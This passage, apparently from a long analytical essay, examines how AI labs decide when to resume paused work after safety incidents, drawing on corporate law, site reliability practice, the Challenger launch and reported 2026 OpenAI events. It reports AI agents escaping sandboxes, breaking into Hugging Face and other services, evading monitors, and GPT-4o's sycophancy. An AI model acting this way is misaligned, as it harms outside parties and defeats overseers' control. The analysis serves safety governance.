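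Constantin thought the important change was that no single team now saw the whole picture. That would make a restart decision harder to get right. In early July, for example, one OpenAI team did not know what another had seen in May. But that failure happened before the reported change, so the old arrangement had not prevented it. Neither account shows that the listing made anyone less careful about a particular model.

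### The race against other labs

Executives at AI labs can argue for resuming work on safety grounds. A lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and then has less influence over how safely the industry develops AI, so the pause may make nobody safer. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it loosened its commitment to pause in February 2026.

Whether a lab loses ground by pausing alone depends on how long the pause lasts, and no lab has kept the lead for long anyway. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for some behaviours, for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 in September, and its sales surged. This is only one case, and the model was presumably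 close to finished, but it shows that a lab can stop some training for two weeks and remain competitive.

A longer pause would set a lab back further, especially if AI systems are beginning to speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company must use its models to build better models or lose to rivals that do. If so, a lab that stopped for six months might be more than six months behind when it resumed. But Anthropic was explaining to investors why it needed to spend heavily, so the prospectus is not independent evidence that progress compounds this way.

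A leading lab plausibly has more influence, since governments consult it and other companies copy its methods. But a lab can also influence others by pausing. Toner called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling safety concerns. A lab that restarts whenever a rival comes close never uses the influence it is protecting. Executives who rely on this argument should be able to say what finding would make them stop, even if they would lose their lead.

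Whether one lab's pause helps depends mainly on the danger it is meant to address. It may do little if the danger is that some company will build a system nobody can control. After a safety incident, the danger is usually narrower, because the same lab's agents may go out of bounds again on the same machines. Stopping those agents removes that danger whatever other companies do. If OpenAI had kept its cyber tests stopped after 5 July, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened, even if every rival had kept working. The race argument is therefore weakest when a lab is deciding whether to restart after an incident.

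### Calls to slow down together

Every lab can make the race argument about every other lab, and if they all accept it, none stops. In 2026 several companies responded by proposing to slow down together. According to Axios, the leading developers had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, by mid-August. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

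That same month Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, though he acknowledged some might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, a leading OpenAI scientist, supported voluntary pauses until the industry agreed on safety standards, Siddiqui reported.

None of this requires a lab to go first. Anthropic agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff, regardless of what its competitors did. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Labs would also need a way to check that their rivals had stopped, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products might raise problems under competition law.

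Toner has argued that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than impose a fixed delay. This idea suits a restart decision better than a general slowdown, because a lab can keep one test programme shut down until it has tested the repair, without needing its competitors to cooperate.

### The cost that shows and the harm that does not

Executives can see at any time how a pause is hurting the business. Finance staff know how far revenue is below target, research managers know how many machines are idle, and the sales team knows which customers have complained. Nobody can give executives a similar account of the attacks the pause prevented.

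Suppose a lab pauses a test programme for three weeks and nothing goes wrong. The pause may have prevented a break-in, or the repair may have been good enough on the first day. Either way, the lab's records show three weeks of costs and no incident, so an executive who doubted the pause has no reason to change their mind. After several such pauses, people may come to believe that their safety staff are too cautious.

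A restart that goes well misleads people in a similar way. If agents have a one in ten chance of escaping after a hasty repair, nine in ten hasty restarts will look like good decisions. People can learn from the failures only if they notice them, and in July OpenAI noticed its own a week late.

Insurance often helps companies with this problem, since a premium puts a price on an accident that has not happened. But it may not work for the worst AI incidents. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Much of the harm would also fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose losses would not appear in OpenAI's revenue reports.

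Before restarting, a lab can have testers attack the repaired system to get some evidence of the harm that a longer pause could prevent. If the testers escape the sandbox, executives can weigh an actual escape against the daily cost of waiting. If they fail after a serious attempt, the case for restarting is stronger. Without such a test, executives have to compare a precise cost with a guess about harm, and under pressure they may well trust the precise figure too much.

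### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's corporation and Anthropic, gives directors much more freedom to accept an expensive pause than is commonly believed. Many people think directors must put profit first, which would make such a pause almost a breach of duty.

Under the business judgement rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Shareholders who want a court to examine the decision itself must first overcome that presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest. The rule should therefore protect a board that delayed a restart for a month because it feared another break-in and the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow. It would equally protect an informed and honest decision to restart at once.

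The popular belief that the law requires directors to maximise profit has some basis. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary business corporation may not adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's economic value for its shareholders. Directors who sell control of a company must generally seek the best price. Neither rule requires them to maximise this quarter's revenue or resume a training run.

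OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware's statute protects any balance that a person of sound judgement could approve, provided the directors are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general go further by barring its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

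All this allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. Under the statute, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance. If a lab's AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company could sue the lab for damages, but it could not ask a court to enforce the lab's public purpose.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million following an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. Under later decisions, they can be liable if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, and for many years they almost always lost.

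*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims look more realistic. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and halted production, then ran so short of cash that it had to seek outside investment. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. For a lab that sells only AI, control over its models seems at least as central.

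### Boeing's board after the first crash

The closest legal precedent for a restart decision concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, which stayed in service after a fatal crash. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

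Boeing shareholders filed a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf. Their complaint could draw on the board's papers because they had used their legal right to inspect company records. On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on the directors' request to dismiss the case.

According to her opinion, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Managers' reports to the directors dealt mainly with production and the business. Management first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash roughly a week after it happened. The directors held their first call about it on 23 November, more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. They accepted assurances from Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, that the aircraft was safe, and treated the crash largely as a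 publicity problem and a legal risk. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they considered an investigation of their own and decided to put it off, at least until regulators had finished theirs.

Zurn allowed the oversight claim against the directors to proceed on both possible grounds, because the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no real system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. David Calhoun, then the lead director, had publicly described a much quicker and more active response than the board's records showed. Zurn gave weight to his statements because they suggested that the directors knew what they ought to have done, which made their failure to do it look more like bad faith. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

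Zurn ruled before any trial, when a court must accept properly supported allegations and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. She therefore did not find that the directors had broken the law, and no court ever decided whether they had. The parties agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the court approved the settlement early in 2022. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees to raise concerns.

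According to the court, production continued without the board having to press anyone. Managers said the aircraft was safe, the directors did not check, and airlines kept flying it. After a first incident, an AI lab's directors could similarly accept management's word that the staff had fixed the problem.

Directors who fear a lawsuit over lost revenue have misjudged their legal position, because they are at greater legal risk if they let work resume without asking what went wrong than if they keep it stopped until they know. The precedent does not specify how long a board must pause. Zurn did not hold that Boeing's directors had to ground the fleet after the first crash, and a board that investigated seriously and then made the wrong decision would have a strong defence. The personal threat to directors also seems modest when insurers pay the whole settlement.

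## When a fast restart is right and when it is not

Directors must decide how long to keep work stopped while they wait to learn what went wrong, and sometimes they should restart almost immediately. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, the usual rule is to restore the service first and find the cause later. OpenAI's staff did much the same when they rebuilt the compromised package service in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

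### The case for speed

The most obvious reason to restart quickly is that people rely on the service. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and other companies run their own products on OpenAI's models. After an outage on 26 December 2024, ChatGPT took more than nine hours to recover fully, and OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that long outages can affect customers' "products, businesses, and lives".

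Stopping a model can also weaken cyber defences. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give "critical cyber defenders" access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which finds software vulnerabilities and takes malware apart, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026). If OpenAI withdrew such a model after an incident, the defenders would lose it at once, while attackers would keep their tools. Labs may soon have the same problem internally. OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A lab that depended on these models would lose part of its own protection if it stopped them all.

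Long pauses also delay safety research. When OpenAI moved paused work to more secure systems after the Hugging Face attack, it prioritized safety and alignment work, presumably because each week without that work did some harm.

A long stop can make the restart riskier, because changes pile up in the meantime. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues warn in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that long gaps between releases make it very hard to judge whether any one change is safe. Their example is a payments outage at Google in March 2022. Engineers had deleted a database field after removing every use of it from the code, but one slowly updated part of the system was still running the old code.

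The argument for restoring service before diagnosing the fault is that outages hurt people. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to first get the system working as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic to machines that still work or by switching off some features, and to ignore the instinct to look for the cause straight away.

A Google engineer explained in an essay for the publisher O'Reilly that teams should have remedies ready that work without a full diagnosis, because users suffer until someone restores the service and diagnosis is very hard to speed up. The most common remedy is to return to the last version that worked. If this takes ten minutes and finding the fault takes four hours, a team that insists on understanding the fault first gives its users almost four more hours of outage, and it usually learns nothing it could not have learned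 afterwards from the logs.

Even in an ordinary outage, a hasty fix can do damage. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried a risky way to reduce the load and caused a chain of further failures. Walcer and colleagues concluded that a fix should be no riskier than the severity of the outage justifies.

### The outage of 11 December 2024

All of OpenAI's services were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours on 11 December 2024. TechInformed reported that OpenAI was in the middle of "12 Days of OpenAI", a campaign of daily product releases, but the company said no recent launch was to blame. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the cause was a new monitoring tool, which engineers had tried on a test cluster of servers the day before without seeing any problem.

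On OpenAI's largest clusters, thousands of machines running the tool overwhelmed the control plane, the software that manages each cluster, with demanding requests. Without the control plane, the company's services could not look up one another's addresses. Each machine had stored recent addresses, which hid the damage for a while as the tool continued to spread.

| Pacific time | What happened |
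|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merged the change, which started the automatic rollout |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The tool reached every cluster |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts went to engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers began to have minor problems, and engineers identified the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers began moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers was at its worst |
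| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovered |
| 5:45 pm | ChatGPT and the service for developers had largely recovered |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters had recovered |

Three minutes after the first alert, the engineers had identified the tool they had to remove. But they could remove it only through the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They simultaneously tried shrinking the clusters, blocking the demanding requests and giving the control plane more capacity. Together, these steps restored enough access to remove the tool.

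This example illustrates the rule imperfectly, because the engineers found the immediate cause so quickly that they never had to choose between diagnosis and repair. But they still followed the rule by restoring service before they changed the rollout process that had let the fault through, and before they made sure that an overloaded control plane could not lock them out again. OpenAI still had no emergency access to the control plane when it published its account.

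OpenAI was therefore running its services with a known weakness, which was reasonable. If the same fault had returned, alerts would have gone off within minutes, and the likely damage was another afternoon without ChatGPT. Keeping everything off until engineers had built an emergency way in would have caused a much longer outage than the one it was meant to prevent.

### Where the rule breaks down

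Restoring first makes sense when the downtime is what causes the harm, the state engineers return to was safe, and people would notice a recurrence and could reverse it. All three conditions held in December 2024, but any of them may not hold after a safety incident.

In July 2026, the harm came from running agents, which broke into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. For a similar situation, in which a fault may be corrupting data beyond repair, Google advises that freezing the system can be better than keeping it running.

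An earlier state is worth restoring only if it did not contain the problem. O'Reilly's *Design for Recovery* points out that undoing a faulty release can bring back old security holes. *Recovery and Aftermath*, by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues, describes a common version of this mistake, in which a team rebuilds its machines from a snapshot that contains the same vulnerable software the intruder exploited. It also advises responders to look for variants of an attack, because an intruder may have entered only one server while twenty others run the same flawed program.

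An AI lab can avoid all these mistakes and still have the model that caused the incident, as OpenAI did when its tests resumed on 7 July. Another of its unreleased models was unusually persistent that summer. OpenAI wrote that this model often kept trying when it met a barrier, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

Users notice within minutes when ChatGPT is down, but OpenAI took a week to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood later found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

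A lab that has not looked for wider damage may also wrongly think an incident is over. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, warns that responders who search superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue on other targets. By late October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of its own search.

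Some harm is also permanent. A lab can replace stolen passwords, but once other secrets are public, it is very hard to stop people from seeing them, as the computer scientist Butler Lampson observed in a National Academies publication.

People who deal with break-ins often wait longer to restore service than people who deal with outages. Perry and colleagues say they would often recover almost immediately from a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service to knock it offline, because the downtime is the harm. They may also start planning at once when an intruder has full control of the infrastructure, but carry out the recovery only when they fully understand what the intruder did. Otherwise the intruder may see the repairs begin and destroy whatever is still within reach. NIST recommends correcting the root causes before a restored system goes back into use, although it accepts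 that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal.

Some of this advice suits human intruders better than AI agents. Responders sometimes leave a human intruder alone for a while, because removing them too early would reveal what the responders know. A lab can stop its own agents by ending the test, and it should do so as soon as it suspects a problem. It needs to be patient when deciding whether to restart.

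A lab can also restart in stages. After the attack, OpenAI first brought back a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then assessed the paused jobs one by one. A staged restart addresses much of the argument for speed, because a lab can often restart a security tool or a safety experiment while the riskier work stays off.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI found that the fastest remedy was also the most cautious one. On 24 and 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

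Some expert testers who tried the update before its release said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test to compare the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

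User approval was a particularly poor check on this fault, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, which it believes probably made the problem worse. The A/B test therefore measured something close to what the training had encouraged.

OpenAI watched how people used the update for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. They finished roughly four days after the release.

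The restore-first rule worked here even though the harm came from a running model, because the rollback took that model out of use and left people with a working ChatGPT. OpenAI did not need to know the cause before acting. Even on 2 May it had only an early assessment that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. The previous version was also open to criticism, but OpenAI knew much more about how it behaved with hundreds of millions of users. The rollback could not undo anything users had done that weekend with the model's encouragement.

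The closest thing to a restart would have been releasing the update's improvements again. OpenAI promised more caution with future releases. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

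These changes move some of the burden of proof onto the people who want to launch, because testers who are uneasy about a model no longer need a number to back up their concern. OpenAI did not specify how strong testers' unease must be to stop a release.

### Putting a price on waiting

Without a safe earlier version to return to, a lab has to decide how long an investigation is worth. A simple model helps with this. Let *p* be the chance that the incident recurs if work restarts now, and *H* the cost of the harm if it does. Let *r* be the share of that risk that *t* days of investigation would remove, and *c* the cost of each day's delay. Waiting prevents an expected harm of *r* × *p* × *H* and costs *c* × *t*, so it pays if

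*r* × *p* × *H* > *c* × *t*

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lab has paused a training run or test programme after an incident. If it restarts immediately, there is a 40 per cent chance of another incident, which would do $2 billion of harm. A two-week investigation would remove 60 per cent of that risk. Each day of delay costs $20 million, which is well below OpenAI's daily revenue because the lab's products are still on sale. Waiting prevents 0.6 × 0.4 × $2 billion = $480 million of expected harm and costs 14 × $20 million = $280 million, so the lab should wait.

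Now suppose the lab would bear only a tenth of the harm, and the rest would fall on companies whose servers its agents broke into. The lab's own gain from waiting is $48 million, far less than the $280 million cost of waiting, so it restarts. Everyone combined would have been $200 million better off if it had waited. The executives could agree with the safety staff on every number and still restart if they counted only the company's losses.

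The lab's interest matches everyone else's only if it bears at least 58 per cent of the harm ($280 million divided by $480 million). Lawsuits, fines and lost customers all raise its share. California's suit against OpenAI could raise it for future incidents, whatever a court decides about this one.

A lab can also use the model to decide when to end an investigation. With these numbers, the whole risk amounts to $800 million of expected harm, so another day is worthwhile if it removes at least 2.5 per cent of the original risk. Most investigations probably find the obvious problems early, so suppose the first week removes 45 per cent of the risk and the second another 15 per cent. Each week costs $140 million. The first prevents $360 million of expected harm and the second $120 million, so the lab should restart after one week, although two weeks would still be better than none. A lab that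 bore a tenth of the harm would need each day to remove 25 per cent of the original risk, and few investigations can do that for long.

Some evidence suggests that investigation removes risk. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September 2026 and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them out of sandboxes and onto the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws before resuming training after 11 days, and that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Nobody can calculate *r* from this without knowing how many flaws remain.

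### What the model leaves out

The chance of recurrence is usually a guess, and the decision can depend on it. In the example, waiting two weeks is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 23 per cent. An executive who thinks it is 20 per cent and a safety researcher who thinks it is 40 per cent will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula, and a handful of past incidents will not show which of them is right. Anyone can choose *p* to get the answer they want, so people should write down their estimates before they work out the result.

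The formula works poorly when another incident might kill people or leave an AI system running that nobody could shut down, because no one can put a sensible value on that harm. A lab can enter a figure for *H* so large that the result is to wait for years, or leave the harm out because nobody can measure it and get a result that favors restarting tomorrow. It is better for a lab to set in advance the highest chance of such an outcome it will accept, and to keep to that limit whatever it loses by waiting.

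The example also counts only the lab's losses from a delay. Users may lose from it too, which can reverse the result. If the delay cost them $15 million a day, the total cost of two weeks would be $490 million, slightly more than the $480 million of harm prevented, and an immediate restart would be better. A lab that ignores other people's losses can therefore restart too late as well as too soon. It is more likely to wait too long when it has withdrawn a product that people depend on, and to restart too soon after an incident in an internal test that could harm people outside the lab.

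Safeguards can also keep costing money after a restart. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. An executive may blame this expense on the investigation that led to the monitoring, but it is part of the cost of running such models safely.

Finally, a two-week investigation may find nothing. If the search was good, that is evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. Suppose *p*, the chance that there is a flaw which will cause another incident, is 40 per cent, and testers would find such a flaw six times out of ten. If they find nothing, *p* falls to about 21 per cent. A second search of the same length and quality would prevent about $253 million of expected harm and cost $280 million, so the lab should restart.

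That reasoning holds only if the testers had a real chance of finding the flaw.

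## How pressure changes a safety judgement without an order

Testers can miss problems without anyone telling them to, because a release date can cut their search short. Colleagues can ask a doubter for proof that nobody could supply, describe the incident so that a small repair seems enough, or remember how often the same warning came to nothing. People who have watched a critic leave may also keep their own doubts to themselves.

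Most of the documented cases involve warnings from before an accident. An executive who dismisses such a warning is weighing danger against deadlines when nothing has gone wrong yet, and might behave quite differently in the week after an attack. Some cases may not involve pressure at all, because informed people can disagree in good faith about the same evidence, and in a badly organised company a warning may never reach anyone who could act on it.

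### When the date is fixed

Teams usually plan a launch backwards from its date, with testing near the end. If training finishes two weeks late and the date doesn't move, testing loses two weeks, although nobody has decided that less testing is enough. People also want stronger evidence before they accept a late finding, because a serious fault that engineers could repair with six weeks left means cancelling the launch with two days left.

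In an early case at OpenAI, safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before a May 2024 launch date set by the company's leaders, The Washington Post reported that July. Unnamed employees said they had felt pressured to hurry, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned within days of the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had been at odds with the leadership for some time, so his complaint was probably not about GPT-4o alone.

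The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) provides more direct evidence. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

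The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concern, and others in which staff asked about weaknesses in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. It is less clear whether the reporters saw the executives' reply or only heard about it. The employees spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. The article does not identify the executives who replied. It says that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, but it does not say that either of them wrote the reply.

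OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and was strengthening security in research and testing. He acknowledged "a need to move faster". In his published remarks, he did not deny the exchange about release dates. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

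If the employees' account is accurate, this is the clearest known case of production pressure at an AI lab, because the executives gave the date as their reason. If they had said the existing monitoring was good enough, it would have been an ordinary disagreement.

The date also made the testing itself less safe. In most industries a hurried schedule weakens testing as a safeguard, but OpenAI's cyber tests were themselves dangerous because they ran capable agents with some safeguards switched off. A schedule that treats such a test as one more step before release is likely to leave no time to guard the test itself. Better monitoring would plausibly have shortened the week OpenAI took to discover its part in the attack.

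Poor organisation may explain some of the response too, because outside researchers had similar trouble with reports that had no bearing on any launch. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said his team's report of a flaw that exposed users' private chats sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company. When the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised. Both cases suggest that OpenAI handled security reports badly in general.

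The two employees gave their warning before any attack. Nobody has reported that an executive used a release date to argue for restarting the cyber tests on 7 July.

### Who has to prove what

In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. About two hours later, their managers advised launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from most of the teleconference's participants.

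The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said it was like pushing a brick into a crack rather than pushing in a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and soot had got past the first ring. The forecast for the next morning was 26°F (−3°C).

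The engineers had little time to prepare. NASA had called off that day's launch at 12:36 pm because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Thiokol's engineers met about the forecast around 2:30 pm, and by 8:45 pm they were presenting charts to NASA, some handwritten. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back, but what he showed was all he had.

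Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, who said he could not recommend a launch either. Mulloy replied that the engineers' data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

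At some point that evening, Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch condition the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. He did not think the people in Utah, where Thiokol's engineers were, had heard that remark.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion within Thiokol lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson objected again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data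 were inconclusive, and recommended launching.

Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed. Mulloy denied that Marshall had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data" because NASA did not find the recommendation acceptable. Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

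Lund's own explanation was that the burden of proof had shifted. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Nobody had announced the change, and Lund said it took him several days to notice it, though Boisjoly felt it at the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

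No one can prove that a system will fail when failure is only a possibility. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that a repaired system will fail again. Even if everyone agrees on that figure, the decision depends on who has to make the case. Work resumes if objectors must show that the system will fail, but stays stopped if those who want to restart must show that failure is unlikely. At Thiokol, the managers treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch, when under the usual rule it was a reason to wait.

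NASA had real reasons to doubt the engineers' case. Its officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold launch was blacker and there was much more of it, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Mulloy could point to two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, although neither used a real joint.

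The customer's displeasure explains the managers' change of mind better than the ordinary disagreement about the data does, because the data hardly changed between nine o'clock and eleven. The one new point that Mason recalled from the half-hour break was that O-rings still sealed after engineers had deliberately cut large pieces out of them. Those tests were about damage, but the engineers mainly worried that a cold ring would move too slowly. Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching.

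Because of poor organisation, the argument then did not reach the people with authority over the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to raise it with the next level of management. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

The burden of proof can shift just as quietly in an AI lab after an incident. Before a release, somebody usually has to show that the model is safe enough. But when a test programme has already run for months, its staff may see restarting it as a return to normal and expect anyone who objects to explain what is still wrong. An engineer who suspects that agents will find another way out cannot identify it, because any known route would already have been closed. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI was in that position on 7 July.

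### A problem small enough to fix

An investigation ends when investigators have answered its question, so whoever chooses the question largely decides how long work stays stopped. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff could have asked how agents had taken over the package service, or why agents kept looking for ways around their limits. They could answer the first question over a weekend, but answering the second might have kept the tests off for weeks.

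Even careful people are drawn to the narrow question of what failed, because an identifiable team can take it on and finish, while an investigation into everything that might be wrong with a model never ends. The narrow description is also often correct. In the December 2024 outage, a faulty monitoring tool was the whole immediate problem. It helps to check whether the proposed repair would stop the same behaviour by a different route. OpenAI's repair of the package service did not, and its agents were back on the internet within about a day.

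NASA's managers had similarly reduced the question of why hot gas was reaching the O-rings to whether one test was done properly. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at Marshall believed they could safely fly with eroded O-rings as long as technicians checked each joint for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch.

Formal categories can also keep a problem from being reported, even when nobody is trying to hide it. The booster project did not classify erosion as an "anomaly", so it never entered the log that would have brought it before senior managers flight after flight. Mulloy defended not telling them about the O-ring dispute by saying that it had broken no launch rule, which was true because no rule covered joint temperature. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no rule covered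 surface temperatures either.

A lab can also narrow what is learned about an incident by limiting what investigators may see. OpenAI staff disagreed about the scope of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to The Wall Street Journal. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher and OpenAI's technical contact with METR, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

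This looks like an ordinary disagreement, because a company has good reason to protect its designs and nobody has suggested that Glaese wanted a faster restart. But the limits left outsiders with little basis for judging the decision to resume the cyber tests, because the review covered only a short period.

### Getting used to warnings

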